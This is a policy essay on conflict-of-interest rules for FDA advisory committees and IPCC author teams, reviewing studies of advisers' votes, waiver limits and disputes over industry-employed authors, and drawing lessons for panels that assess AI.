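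### The limit on waivers

In 2007, Congress amended the U.S. Code to reduce the share of participants in FDA advisory committee meetings who received waivers. The FDA had to calculate that share for 2007 and keep later years within a falling limit. The limit was 95 per cent of the 2007 share in fiscal 2008, 90 per cent in 2009, and so on down to 75 per cent in 2012. If 10 per cent of participants had waivers in 2007, for example, the limit would have been 9.5 per cent in 2008 and 7.5 per cent in 2012. The law also required the FDA to favour new members who were unlikely to need waivers later.

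In the first year under the limit, 47 of the 781 participants, or 6 per cent, received waivers, according to the FDA's *Annual Report on the Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Vacancies* (2009). Vacant seats rose from 168 to 210 over the same year. While the limit was in force, Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, said that the conflict standards had made recruitment difficult, the blog Eye on FDA reported.

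The effect of the limit itself is unclear. Pham-Kanter (2014) and Cooper and Golec (2019), two studies that GAO reviewed, found that waivers on the drug committees became less frequent between 1997 and the early 2010s. They linked the decline after late 2008 to the new law. But the decline had begun years before the limit, and the ten-step guidance that the FDA issued in August 2008 may also have made its staff stricter.

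Congress removed the limit in 2012. The trade publication Pink Sheet predicted in *Conflict of Interest Reform* that the FDA might not change its practice much but would find it easier to fill committee seats. Up to 24 per cent of them had been empty that year. For a few years, figures in the annual reports fit the prediction well.

| Fiscal year | Participants with a waiver | Seats vacant |
|---|---|---|
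| 2008 | 6.0% | 35% |
| 2014 | 0.26% | 15% |
| 2015 | 0.11% | 11% |
| 2016 | 0.76% | 11% |
| 2024 | 2.7% | 28% |

The FDA granted very few waivers in 2014 and 2015, so it did not fill the seats that way. The 2012 law also dropped the instruction to favour members who were unlikely to need waivers, and required the FDA to ask professional societies, patient groups and others for candidates at least every 180 days. Either change might have helped recruitment, as might better work by the agency's staff.

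Waivers later became more common, rising from 9 in fiscal 2020 to 26 in 2021, an increase the FDA attributed largely to three meetings. There were 22 in 2022 and 23 in 2023. By 2024, waivers and vacancies were both well above their mid-2010s levels. Vacancies depend on more than conflict rules, so these figures don't support a confident claim that strict limits cause vacancies or that generous waivers reduce them. They also don't show whether members with waivers voted differently from the others, which researchers have studied separately.

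### Removals in 2025

In April 2025 the FDA's new commissioner, Martin Makary, announced that employees of companies the agency regulates would no longer serve as official members of its advisory committees, except on committees that must by law include an industry representative. He said their membership suggested a "cozy relationship" with industry. They could still attend meetings and present their views, and the FDA would make rare exceptions when only a company employee had the necessary expertise.

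The policy will probably improve appearances more than it changes votes. On the opioid committees, for instance, the industry representative has no vote, and everyone in the room knows whom the representative speaks for. A voting member with shares or a consulting contract has a more serious conflict, and the FDA already had procedures for that, as a critic pointed out in Inside Health Policy's *In Vague Announcement, FDA Says It Will Cut Ad Comm Conflicts*. But a non-voting member can still sway a discussion, and moving company representatives to the public part of the meeting would reduce that influence.

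In June the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., went much further and dismissed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), which advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention on vaccines. He cited conflicts of interest (Al-Faruque, *This Week at FDA*, 2025).

The FDA's own vaccine committee draws on similar specialists, and its records give some idea of how common conflicts are in this field. In fiscal 2008 the FDA granted four waivers for 38 attendances at that committee's meetings. In fiscal 2024 it granted none for 65 attendances, and potential conflicts kept only five of the 80 people it contacted from attending. ACIP had different members and answered to a different agency, so its rate may have differed. But if conflicts were about as rare there, ACIP could have handled them through recusals at individual meetings.

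Dismissing a whole committee removes members with no financial ties along with those who have them. It also lets the person who dismissed them choose all their successors, who may have conflicts or strong biases too. A government that disliked an AI panel's advice could do the same, and could easily cite members' grants and former employers as grounds. Clear published standards, applied to each member separately, would make a wholesale dismissal harder to justify.

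The FDA's committees also held only 15 days of meetings in 2025, down from 41 in 2024, according to *Trump 2.0's Health Policy Playbook* by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen. That year the agency held five "expert panels", which its officials told GAO are not subject to the federal law on advisory committees.

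## How FDA advisers with financial ties have voted

FDA advisers with financial ties to drug companies have mostly voted much like their colleagues. In some studies they supported new drugs slightly more often, and in others there was no clear difference. The main exception is that advisers who sat on an advisory board for the drug's maker but not for its competitors were far more likely to vote for the drug.

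Committee votes are a good place to look for the effects of a conflict of interest because several people judge the same evidence on the same day, and their votes and waivers are on the record. The votes also matter because the FDA did what its committee recommended in 262 of 298 cases (88 per cent) between 2010 and 2021, according to research by Joseph Daval described in Harvard Gazette's *Just who gets a say at FDA public drug approval hearings* (2025). When the two disagreed, the FDA was more likely than its advisers to favour approval, as Daval and colleagues report in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*.

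### The first studies of votes

*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie et al., 2006) analysed 221 meetings of the FDA's drug committees from 2001 to 2004. Peter Lurie worked at the time at Public Citizen, which had threatened to sue the FDA for disclosing too little about its advisers' interests. At 73 per cent of the meetings, at least one member or voting consultant disclosed a financial conflict.

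The researchers used one question from each of the 76 meetings that had a suitable yes-or-no vote on a specific drug. They compared members with and without ties at the same meeting, then combined the results across meetings. This design is sensible because the people being compared saw the same evidence. But a meeting can't show a difference if the vote was unanimous or nobody had a tie, so the main comparison used only 23 meetings.

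At those meetings, members with a tie to the drug's maker or a competitor were 10 per cent more likely to vote for the drug. For example, if 60 per cent of the other members voted for it, about 66 per cent of those with ties would.

The extra support came from members with ties to competitors, who might have been expected to oppose the drug. Members with ties to the drug's maker seemed less likely to support it, but this result came from 11 meetings and could easily be chance.

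The FDA argued that the study had pooled ties to the drug's maker with ties to its competitors. A yes vote helps the maker but may hurt a competitor, so the FDA wanted to know whether members favoured the particular company that paid them. It hired a research firm, Eastern Research Group, to repeat the analysis with more data. *Financial Conflict-of-Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings* (Ackerley, Eyraud and colleagues, 2009) extended the analysis to early 2008 and added committees on medical devices and on vaccines and other biological products, for a total of 172 meetings.

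The table shows the probability that members with ties voted yes, divided by the probability that members without ties did. A value of 1 means no difference, and the brackets show the 95 per cent confidence interval.

| Company with which members had a tie | Lurie and colleagues, 2001–2004 | Ackerley and colleagues, 2001–2008 |
|---|---|---|
| The product's maker | 0.74 (0.39–1.39) | 0.85 (0.66–1.10) |
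| A competitor | 1.20 (1.12–1.28) | 1.13 (0.98–1.29) |
| Either | 1.10 (1.03–1.17) | 1.07 (0.95–1.21) |

In the larger sample, every interval includes 1. A second method simulated how members with ties would have voted if they had behaved like their colleagues. It still found a difference for members with ties to a competitor, who cast 95 yes votes, compared with about 83 in the simulation. Ackerley and colleagues reused 74 of the original 76 meetings, which partly explains why the two studies resemble each other and means the second doesn't independently confirm the first.

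The FDA took the original results as evidence that money does not taint votes, since members seemed to vote against their financial interests. Lurie's group suggested instead that a tie to any drug company might reflect a favourable attitude to the industry. A doctor who thinks new drugs usually do more good than harm may be more willing both to consult for companies and to vote for their products. The studies would then be measuring a bias as well as a conflict of interest. The FDA asked the better question about conflicts, but it had too few members with ties to the product's maker to answer it well.

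Both studies also treated all financial ties alike. Most ties were fairly small, and 83 per cent of the consulting arrangements in the larger sample were worth $10,000 or less. Averaging all the ties together could hide a strong effect from a few large ones.

### Removing members with ties

Even if ties influence individual votes, they may not change a committee's recommendation. Both teams tested this by recounting each vote without the members who had ties. For example, if four members of a 12-member committee had ties to the company that makes two drugs under review, the recount would include only the other eight members' votes on each drug.

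| Invented vote | Four members with ties | Eight other members | Full committee | Effect of removing the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 4 yes, 0 no | 5 yes, 3 no | 9 yes, 3 no | Still in favour |
| Drug B | 4 yes, 0 no | 3 yes, 5 no | 7 yes, 5 no | Changes to against |

The four members lean heavily towards both drugs. Without their votes, the committee would still back drug A but would reject drug B. The average lean in real votes is much smaller. If three members of a 12-person committee each become 10 percentage points more likely to vote yes, they add an average of 0.3 yes votes per meeting, which can change the result only if the others are almost evenly divided.

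Lurie and colleagues found that removing members with financial ties would not have changed the result of any meeting. In the larger sample, removing them would have changed 7 of 139 results. Four decisions would have become tied votes, two tied votes would have become decisions, and only one decision would have been reversed. Four of the changes would have been unfavorable to the product and three favorable.

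In May 2007, an FDA advisory committee voted 9–6 that the benefits of FluMist, a nasal flu vaccine, outweighed its risks for children aged 12 to 59 months with no history of wheezing. Excluding members with financial ties would have reversed the result, so at least four of the nine supporters must have had ties.

Lurie's group also reported that removing members with ties usually made the margin less favourable to the drug, but this is weak evidence that those members leaned towards approval. Removing any member from a 10–0 vote for a drug reduces the margin. When Ackerley and colleagues excluded unanimous meetings, removing members with ties made the margin less favourable at 38 meetings, more favourable at 27 and left it unchanged at nine.

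In 2021, the FDA's cancer committee held six votes on whether three immunotherapies should keep "accelerated approvals", which the agency grants on early evidence while companies collect more. According to Pink Sheet's *Cancer Accelerated Approval On Trial*, members with waivers voted to keep the approvals more than three-quarters of the time, compared with two-thirds for members without conflicts. Without the members who had waivers, one of the six results would have been different.

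That modest difference among a few people was enough because one vote was close. In 2005 the gap was much larger at a meeting on the risks of COX-2 inhibitors, a class of painkillers. Members who had received consulting fees from at least one of the makers cast 93 per cent of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56 per cent for members without conflicts. Without the members who had received fees, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market.

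The study by Lurie's group does not include the COX-2 meeting, which took place after the study period. The meeting would have been excluded anyway, because the FDA had not classified it as being about a specific product. The finding that removing advisers with financial ties changed no results therefore covers a narrower set of meetings than it may seem to.

A recount also leaves the removed members' seats empty, whereas the FDA might have invited replacements. Nobody knows how those replacements would have voted or what they would have said to the other members. A recount is useful for measuring how much a result depended on certain votes, but it doesn't show what the committee would have decided under a stricter conflict rule.

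### One company or several

Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*, analysed a much larger dataset of 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 drug committee meetings between 1997 and 2011. She separated members with ties only to the drug's maker, which the FDA calls the sponsor, from members who also had ties to its competitors.

Her results are odds ratios, which compare the odds of a yes vote among members with ties to the odds among members without ties. The odds are the probability of a yes divided by the probability of a no. The last column below converts the ratios into probabilities, assuming that members without ties have a 50% chance of voting yes.

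| Member's tie | Odds ratio | Chance of a yes vote |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 50% |
| Both the sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 | 54% |
| Only the sponsor | 1.49 | 60% |
| On advisory boards only for the sponsor | 4.97 | 83% |

The results for having ties only to the sponsor and for serving on its advisory boards were statistically significant, but the result for having ties to several companies was not.

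An expert who works only for the sponsor may gain from approval and has no other client that approval would hurt. If she also works for the sponsor's competitors, approval might help one client at the expense of another, and she has less to lose by annoying any one of them. Ties to several companies may also be a sign that she is widely respected for her knowledge. Serving on a company's advisory board creates a closer relationship than a single research contract, because members meet the company's staff, discuss its plans and may come to feel partly responsible for the product.

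But companies also choose whom to invite. A company would naturally prefer advisers who already think well of its drug, and they would probably have voted for it without being paid. The advisory-board result therefore reflects both this selection and any effect of the relationship itself. It is also imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 1.6 to 15 by a rough calculation from the published figures. The difference between 1.49 and 1.16 is small enough to be due to chance, so a real difference between advisers with one client and those with several is plausible but not firmly established.

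Pham-Kanter, who now publishes as Genevieve Kanter, later described the results at a health economics conference, which AJMC covered in *ISPOR panelists ask can the FDA advisory committee process be strengthened*. Overall, a tie to the sponsor raised the chance of a yes vote by about 10 percentage points. For members who advised the sponsor or had something like an ownership stake, the chance rose from 50 to 85 per cent. She concluded that conflicts can matter a great deal, but that a tie alone is no reason for outrage.

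For an AI panel judging one company's model, a consultant with five AI companies as clients may be a safer choice than one who works solely for that company. A declaration of interests that asks only whether an expert has worked for AI companies would make the consultant with five clients look worse. The advantage of having several clients disappears if the panel is considering a rule that would be expensive for all five, because their interests are then the same.

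### Why other studies find no effect

*Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, a review of 18 studies by Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand, found mixed evidence on whether members' financial conflicts affect their votes. Some of the studies that found no effect were too small to rule out the one Pham-Kanter reported.

Khan, Elsolh and colleagues (2021), in *Characteristics and conflicts of interest at Food and Drug Administration*, analysed 476 votes at 34 meetings of the committee on gastrointestinal drugs between 1998 and 2018. Members with ties to the sponsor cast only 33 of the votes. Their odds ratio was 1.18, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.56 to 2.39, which includes no effect, Pham-Kanter's estimate of 1.49 and considerably larger effects. The share of votes from members with conflicts fell from 32 per cent in 1996–2000 to about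 10 per cent in 2016–2020, so newer data on this committee may not make the question easier to answer.

The study of appearance issues had a similar weakness. Xu and colleagues (2017) found no association between members' votes and the appearance authorizations they had received for meetings between 2008 and 2014. In *Testimony of Peter Lurie, MD, MPH* (2024), Lurie, who co-wrote the study after moving to the FDA, called the result reassuring but acknowledged the study's limited statistical power. Outside researchers would struggle to repeat the study because the authorizations are confidential. It also combined different kinds of relationships, so we can't learn much from it about any one kind, such as close friendship.

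A more basic problem is that companies seek out accomplished scientists, so financial ties aren't random. In *Experts and Financial Ties*, Kyle and Camara found that committee members with industry ties published more and received more government research grants. They used a mathematical model of voting to estimate skill separately from any bias associated with the ties. Members with ties were both more skilled and more likely to vote for a drug, but removing the ties had only a small effect on the probability of a yes vote. Separating skill from bias depends on the model's assumptions, since neither can be observed directly.

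If experts with ties know more, a high rate of yes votes might mean they recognize good drugs more reliably. Golec and Cooper (2015), in *FDA Advisory Committees*, tested this by comparing votes with two outside standards of a correct decision, the FDA's final decision and the stock market's reaction. Members with conflicts were about 40 per cent less likely than others to disagree with the FDA when it approved a drug. Committees that included such members made up 55 per cent of the sample but only 42 per cent of the approval recommendations that surprised investors.

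Neither standard is very convincing. The FDA decides after seeing the committee's vote, so agreement may partly reflect the committee's influence. Investors try to predict what a committee will recommend, and a recommendation they expected can still be wrong. The 42 per cent also represents only 13 recommendations. *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds* (Gaffney, 2015) points out that the researchers had not checked which drugs later turned out to have safety problems, which might be a better test. The institute that published the report had a Pfizer lawyer on its board of overseers. Readers of a paper about drug-company influence would want to know this, although it does not discredit the analysis.

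In a later paper, *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, Cooper and Golec (2019) found a weak association between conflicts and votes for approval when they used the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict, but the opposite when they used a broader one. Expertise and other personal characteristics explained votes better than conflicts did.

They also studied the 2007 law that limited waivers. After Congress passed it, the members' average expertise fell sharply and votes for approval became more common. If the law caused both changes, it weakened the committees without making them harder on drug companies. But the drugs under review and the FDA's own practices may have changed too, and a before-and-after comparison can't fully separate these causes. Still, AI panels that restrict members with financial ties may risk losing expertise without becoming stricter with companies.

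The FDA could run a better experiment by listing qualified candidates for temporary seats, including some with small ties that it already considers acceptable, and choosing among them by lot. After enough meetings, researchers could compare the votes of members with and without ties. This would not separate the effect of the ties from that of the expertise that comes with them, but it would show what a committee gains or loses by inviting people with small ties.

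### Influence that voting records miss

The voting studies mostly cover people whom the FDA allowed to take part. Its staff had already excluded members whose conflicts they considered too serious, and nobody knows how those members would have voted. Lurie compared this to judging a sieve by what slips through it. The weak average effects may partly result from the FDA's screening, so they are a poor argument for abandoning it. They are an even poorer guide to AI organisations that have never screened their advisers.

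Members can also influence one another. If a respected cardiologist with ties to the sponsor persuades three colleagues to support its drug, all four vote yes, and a comparison of members with and without ties shows no difference. To look for this influence, Lurie's group and the FDA's contractor checked whether drugs did better at meetings where more members had ties, and neither found a statistically significant relationship. But drugs differ in many ways, and a committee might need more specialists with ties when the evidence is difficult.

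*Innovation Adoption by Committee* (Canen and Iaryczower, 2024) used meeting transcripts and a model of how members learn from one another, and found that deliberation made FDA committees' decisions significantly more accurate. Deliberation also gives a member with a conflict a chance to mislead the others, or to explain something they had missed. Gaffney notes that committees also suggest safety warnings and further studies. A member might soften a warning without changing anyone's vote.

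Piller (2018), in *Hidden Conflicts?*, examined payments to 107 doctors who had advised the FDA on 28 drugs approved between 2008 and 2014. Most later received money or research support from the makers of drugs they had voted on or from competitors, and seven received more than $1 million. These payments don't show that the doctors voted with them in mind, since companies often hire prominent specialists. But a doctor who hopes for future work may have an incentive that doesn't appear in a declaration of current interests. An AI evaluator who expects to apply for a job at the company she is testing is in a similar position.

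### Patients, consumers and public speakers

Members of the public can speak at FDA meetings without disclosing their financial ties. Mass General Brigham's *Those with Positive Experiences or Conflicts of Interest Dominate FDA Drug Advisory Meetings* describes a review by Leah Rand and colleagues of 1,481 testimonies from 161 drug meetings between 2015 and 2023. Speakers supported approval in 82 per cent of the testimonies and disclosed a conflict in 43 per cent. Speakers who disclosed a conflict were 11 per cent more likely to support the drug.

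Travel and lodging accounted for more than a third of the reported conflicts, according to PharmaVoice. A company that pays for travel can choose whom to bring, even if the payment is hardly a bribe to a seriously ill person who may be unable to attend without it. Among patients and relatives with personal experience of the drug, often from a clinical trial, 99 per cent supported approval. Companies were presumably less likely to invite people who had been harmed by a drug or had dropped out of its trial. A committee could therefore be misled even if every speaker was honest. Public health advocates without ties to a particular disease were the only group that mostly opposed approval, doing so in 72 per cent of their testimonies.

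Other studies, reviewed by Gentilini and colleagues, also found that speakers with financial ties were more likely to testify favourably, with odds 3.0 to 6.1 times those of other speakers. This evidence is more consistent than the evidence on committee members, perhaps because the FDA screens members but not speakers. It is less clear how much the testimony affects votes, since Rand's study was not designed to measure this.

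Patient and consumer representatives have more power, because they sit on the committee and generally vote. They rarely have direct financial ties to drug companies, but many help to run organisations that do. In *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) examined 234 voting meetings on drugs between 2013 and 2022. They searched for advocacy groups in which each representative had a leading or regularly active role in the year of the meeting, and checked the groups' donors.

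At 38 per cent of the meetings, at least one representative was active in a group that received money from a drug company. At 11 per cent, the group received money from the maker of the drug under review. These figures are probably too low, because the researchers assumed that a group had no such donors if they found none. Representatives often did not disclose their affiliations at the meeting, and even if they had, listeners would not necessarily have known who funded the group.

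The study did not test whether these representatives voted differently. A patient advocate may want a drug approved because people she knows are dying, regardless of who funds her group. But in an earlier survey that Kanter and Mankowitz cite, 12 per cent of patient organisations said they received more than half of their money from the industry.

The FDA's draft guidance treats active participation in a sponsor-funded group as an appearance issue, so the agency may have reviewed some of these ties and authorized them privately, and may not have known about others. On the form that members fill in, the relevant section, "Other Involvements", takes up about 2 per cent of the space and does not explicitly mention advocacy groups. Kanter and Mankowitz recommend asking about these groups directly and publishing the authorizations. An AI panel that appoints someone from a non-profit to represent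 the public would similarly need to ask about the non-profit's donors, including any who own shares in AI companies.

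## The climate panel's rules and the UN panel on AI

The scientists who write reports for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, work in teams for several years. An author with a conflict of interest could influence a report by choosing which studies to cite, wording a key sentence or persuading a colleague in private. Researchers can compare the votes that FDA advisers cast, but outsiders would struggle to detect these kinds of influence, so the IPCC relies heavily on checking authors before they start. The UN's scientific panel on AI, which began work in February 2026, also writes reports, so the IPCC is a natural model for it.

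### Why the IPCC adopted a policy

In 2010 the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, reviewed the IPCC's procedures and recommended a "rigorous" conflict-of-interest policy for the panel's leaders, its main authors and the staff who help prepare reports. The council considered such rules a key part of governing any institution that deals with broad public interests, but it also wanted the IPCC to avoid overburdening its volunteers. The IPCC had no such policy at the time. In a background paper for its member governments, the IPCC (2011) noted that two other large environmental assessments had no conflict rules for their authors either.

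A task group drafted the policy after comparing the rules of other organisations. It found that rules for salaried international officials were little help, because they are mostly meant to stop officials profiting from their organisation's business and might put volunteers off. It learned more from bodies that give scientific advice. The table compares the rules that three of these bodies had in 2011 with the policy the IPCC adopted.

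| Body | Past interests | Shareholdings too small to declare | Who decides | Who can see declarations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US National Academy of Sciences | Not covered | Under $10,000 | Its executive office and lawyers | Confidential, but it discloses a conflict if the person serves anyway |
| World Health Organization (WHO) | Four years of jobs and research support | Under $10,000 | Its secretariat | Other participants learn of potentially significant interests |
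| UK Royal Society | Some large shareholdings | Under £25,000 | The group's chair | Members of the public, by appointment |
| IPCC | Not covered | No fixed amount | Mostly the leaders of each working group | Confidential, with one exception |

The IPCC's choices are closest to those of the US academy, which the InterAcademy Council had suggested as a model. Some governments found the first draft too lax and others too elaborate. Most of those that commented wanted disclosure to be compulsory, and the task group dropped the voluntary option. The group also wanted author teams to include a range of views, and wrote that business, for example, should not be excluded. That decision became important when oil company employees joined the author teams.

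The panel adopted the policy in May 2011 and the procedures for applying it in November. Between those dates it changed its mind about who should make the final decisions. The task group had proposed a committee of five specialists in conflicts of interest, appointed by the IPCC's two parent organisations, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme. Outside appointments would have given the committee some independence from the panel. The panel instead filled the committee with the elected members of its Executive Committee and two lawyers from the parent organisations. In its November decisions, the IPCC (2011) also set up an Expert Advisory Group that the committee could consult, but the current procedures no longer include it. The panel's leaders now make the most difficult decisions about their colleagues, and the two lawyers are the only committee members from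 outside the leadership.

### What counts as a conflict

The current policy, which the IPCC (2011) last amended in 2024, covers the panel's chair and other elected leaders, the lead authors and coordinating lead authors responsible for chapters, the review editors, and the professional staff who support them. It leaves out contributing authors, who supply material but have no decisive role in drafting.

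The policy defines a conflict in two ways that do not quite match. The broader definition includes any current professional, financial or other interest that could significantly impair a person's objectivity or create an unfair advantage for someone. If a reasonable person might question an author's objectivity, the author has a "potential conflict" and must disclose it. The paragraph that separates conflict from bias uses a narrower definition, under which a conflict exists where someone could secure "a direct and material gain through outcomes in an IPCC product". The panel handles bias by choosing authors with different perspectives.

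Suppose the IPCC is recruiting authors for a chapter on electricity. An engineer who owns a patent on a technology the chapter will assess has a conflict under either definition. An economist who has argued for 20 years that nuclear power is too expensive has a bias, and the panel can balance her with someone who disagrees. A salaried analyst at a gas company is harder to classify. Many reasonable people would question his objectivity, but his pay probably won't rise or fall because of one chapter, so he can argue that he has no direct and material gain at stake. An employee of an AI company could make the same argument about a report on AI risk, although her case is weaker if she holds company shares.

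The policy covers only current interests. A pending job application counts, but the possibility of applying later does not. Past interests don't count once they have expired and "cannot reasonably affect current behavior". Someone who left an oil company last month would presumably still raise questions under that wording. But most of the form is in the present tense, so reviewers might learn about the old job only from the attached CV. An AI safety panel with these rules would have to read the CVs carefully.

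The IPCC's final policy is also fairly lenient about board seats. In 2010, interim guidance from one of the IPCC's working groups treated a lead author's seat on the board of an advocacy group as a conflict. Under the final policy, authors should disclose such positions if they are significant and relevant, and the panel decides case by case.

The form covers jobs, consulting, research funding, investments, patents, expert testimony and who pays for the author's travel. Authors must also report whether their IPCC work could "adversely affect" people or organisations with whom they share substantial interests, such as adult children, siblings, close professional colleagues or their own department. This question is broader than the criminal law that applies to FDA advisers, but it is oddly limited to harm, so an author whose brother stands to make money from the report could truthfully answer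 no. The examples also omit spouses, partners and friends, even though every policy the task group studied covered spouses or similar relationships.

A careful author would mention her husband's job anyway, perhaps under the last question, which covers anything else that might seem to affect her objectivity. An AI panel that wanted to know about ties like those behind the 2017 OpenAI grant should ask about them directly.

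### How a case proceeds

A government might nominate as a lead author an economist who is paid to advise a cement company. Before her appointment, she would send her conflict-of-interest form to the technical support unit of her working group, one of the three groups that share the IPCC's assessment. The working group's bureau, made up of its elected leaders, would have to evaluate the form before she could start.

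If the bureau is concerned, it talks to her and, where appropriate, to the government that nominated her. Together they look for a way to resolve the conflict. She might give up the contract, or keep it and recuse herself from discussions of cement. If neither is possible, the bureau can decide that she has a conflict "that cannot be resolved", which normally means she can't take part.

She can then ask the Conflict of Interest Committee to review the decision. The bureau can also refer a difficult case to the committee. The committee should reach a consensus, but if its members still disagree and the matter is particularly urgent, the chair can decide. If the committee rules against her, she can appeal once more, to the IPCC's full Bureau, which considers the case at its next session. She has to obey each decision while she waits for the next. If she is appointed, she reports any changes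 every year.

This procedure treats authors fairly, but it offers less to anyone who thinks the panel has been too lenient. The author can appeal, but a scientist or journalist who objects to her appointment cannot. The people who hear appeals also know one another well, since the working group leaders belong to the full Bureau and some sit on the committee. Members must recuse themselves from their own cases, but the procedures contain no similar rule for cases about a close friend or long-standing co-author.

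The WHO's rules, as the task group described them, included some safeguards that would suit a small field. Experts learned about their teammates' potentially significant interests, so they knew when to be sceptical. The chair generally had to have no declared interests, and no more than half of a team could have any. The WHO also made experts report everything related to the tobacco industry over the previous four years, whether or not they thought it relevant. An AI panel could do the same for the companies that develop the most advanced models, and let members use their own judgement about less important ties.

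### The exception for a unique contribution

In exceptional circumstances, an author can stay despite an unresolved conflict. The working group's bureau refers the case to the committee, which must find that the author would make a "unique contribution" and that the panel can manage the conflict without harm to the report. The committee must then publish the conflict and its reasons for making the exception. The exception is only for authors, so a candidate for the Bureau with an unresolved conflict cannot stand for election.

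In effect this is a waiver, and as with FDA waivers, the public learns about the conflict. The standard is demanding if "unique" is read literally. The task group said of a similar test at the US academy that it may be impossible to prove that nobody else in the world has the right qualifications. An AI panel might find more candidates who pass, because perhaps only a few dozen people have supervised the training of a frontier model, and most of them have worked for a handful of companies.

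The exception also gives a bureau that wants to keep a valuable author a reason to take a relaxed view of her interests. The panel has to publish a conflict only after deciding that the conflict is real and that nobody can resolve it. If a bureau decides that an interest is not a conflict, or that a partial recusal is enough, the matter remains confidential. There is no evidence that any bureau has played down an author's interests to avoid publicity, but outsiders could not tell if one had.

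The secretariat keeps the forms and the records of individual decisions for five years after the assessment cycle ends, then destroys them. This protects the volunteers' privacy, but it also means that nobody can later compare what authors declared with what they wrote.

The committee publishes very little about its work. In its one-page report of March 2026, it wrote that it had reviewed the updated forms of all 46 members of the Bureau and of the task force on greenhouse gas inventories (IPCC, 2026). It had also reviewed the 2025 reports in which the working groups and the task force described how they had handled conflicts. It found everything in order and identified no conflict of interest.

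That result could mean that hardly anyone had a relevant interest, or that dozens of authors declared one and the bureaus judged them all acceptable. The committee could settle this without naming anyone by publishing how many authors declared an interest, how many recused themselves from part of the work and how many the panel turned away. The US auditors who examined the FDA's opioid meetings published figures of this kind.

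### Oil company employees as authors

Campaigners have long objected to IPCC authors who work for fossil fuel companies. More than a hundred groups wrote to the panel's leaders to complain when senior employees of ExxonMobil and the state oil company Saudi Aramco helped write its special report on 1.5°C of warming, according to the Council of Canadians' *108 civil society groups raise industry conflict of interest alarms*.

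The dispute intensified as the panel chose authors for its seventh assessment. In June 2025, opponents called a plan to include an Aramco employee "political capture", as Mathiesen (2025) reported in *Saudis, US drive strife inside global climate science body*. A Saudi spokesperson replied that the country, like other members, engaged constructively so that the panel's work would reflect rigorous science. The Bureau settled the author teams in July, according to the IPCC's *AR7 Climate Change* page. They included Mustafa Babiker, an economist nominated by the Saudi government who had worked for Aramco for almost two decades. As a coordinating lead author, he will help to lead a chapter, as Mathiesen (2025) wrote in *Saudi Aramco employee named lead author of global climate report*.

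In September 2026 the Guardian and several other European news organisations published an investigation of the working group that assesses ways to cut emissions. The Guardian read the biographies of 223 lead authors and found 20 cases, or about 9 per cent, that raised concerns about conflicts of interest. More than half involved Saudi organisations, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Pracownicy giganta naftowego piszą kluczowy raport klimatyczny* (2026). Five of the authors came from a research centre that the Saudi government funds and the country's energy minister chairs. Only two other institutions had as many authors in the working group.

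These cases vary in severity. One professor had done joint research with an Aramco division while working for the IPCC and published a paper with two of the company's scientists, which is a much weaker tie than a salary. Diego Armando Moya-Pinta has been an Aramco scientist since 2022 and is one of 14 lead authors of the chapter on energy systems, which will assess how far the sector can reduce its emissions. The IPCC's list of authors gave his affiliation only as Imperial College London, where he holds an honorary post. Imperial also lists him as one of its 11 authors in Fraser-Baxter's *Imperial researchers take leading role in major IPCC climate report*.

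Nothing suggests that Moya-Pinta concealed his job from the panel, whose forms are confidential. But a reader of the public list would not have known about it. The IPCC could easily fix this by listing every author's current paid employers, without revealing anything about their private lives. An AI panel should do the same from the start, because AI researchers also sometimes combine a company job with a university title.

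The IPCC told reporters that it had identified no conflicts of interest. According to *11 investigadores del IPCC, señalados por sus vínculos con Arabia Saudita* (Agracia, 2026), a blog post that reproduces a French news report, the panel added that professional affiliations are not conflicts in themselves and that it had been possible to resolve the situations in question. This is a defensible reading of the policy, especially of the narrower definition. But if there was something to resolve, readers would want to know how the panel did it, for example whether an Aramco employee recused himself from passages about oil demand or his colleagues simply accepted his assurances.

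Kevin Elliott, who studies research ethics at Michigan State University, thought that a case like Moya-Pinta's should definitely fall under the conflict rules. Julia Steinberger, an IPCC author at the University of Lausanne, objects more generally that disclosure is not enough. She once asked Babiker at breakfast whether his job was a conflict, and by her account, he answered that he had reported it on the form. In Truthout's *ipcc reports analysis of fossil fuel industry excluded from policymakers brief*, she argued that people who fill out forms may still put their employer's interests first.

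Steinberger has a point, but some industry employees could be useful on a team. They may know what it costs to run a refinery or capture carbon from one, and in a country where the state oil company employs many of the energy specialists, excluding its employees would leave few people to nominate. Still, a team could ask them for data or comments on drafts without making them responsible for a chapter. The case against Babiker's role seems stronger than the case against an ordinary lead author from industry, because a coordinating lead author has more influence over the final text.

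Other campaigners have tried to exclude a scientist for nearly the opposite reason. Friederike Otto of Imperial studies how far climate change contributes to particular weather disasters. Allies of the oil industry oppose her part in the new assessment because people suing oil companies have used her research (Clark, Schonhardt and Harvey, 2025, *Climate critics try to discredit IPCC author for linking disasters to global warming*). Under the IPCC's policy, a scientist doesn't have a conflict of interest just because her findings help one side in court. Otto would have to report any expert testimony she was currently giving for a company or other organisation, and the panel would judge whether it mattered.

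The complaints about Babiker and Otto are not equivalent, since Babiker's employer sells oil and Otto's is a university. But a panel that excluded anyone whose objectivity a sizeable group questioned would probably lose both. AI panels will face similar complaints about company researchers and about well-known advocates of regulation. A rule based on paid employment is easier to apply consistently than one based on whom people distrust.

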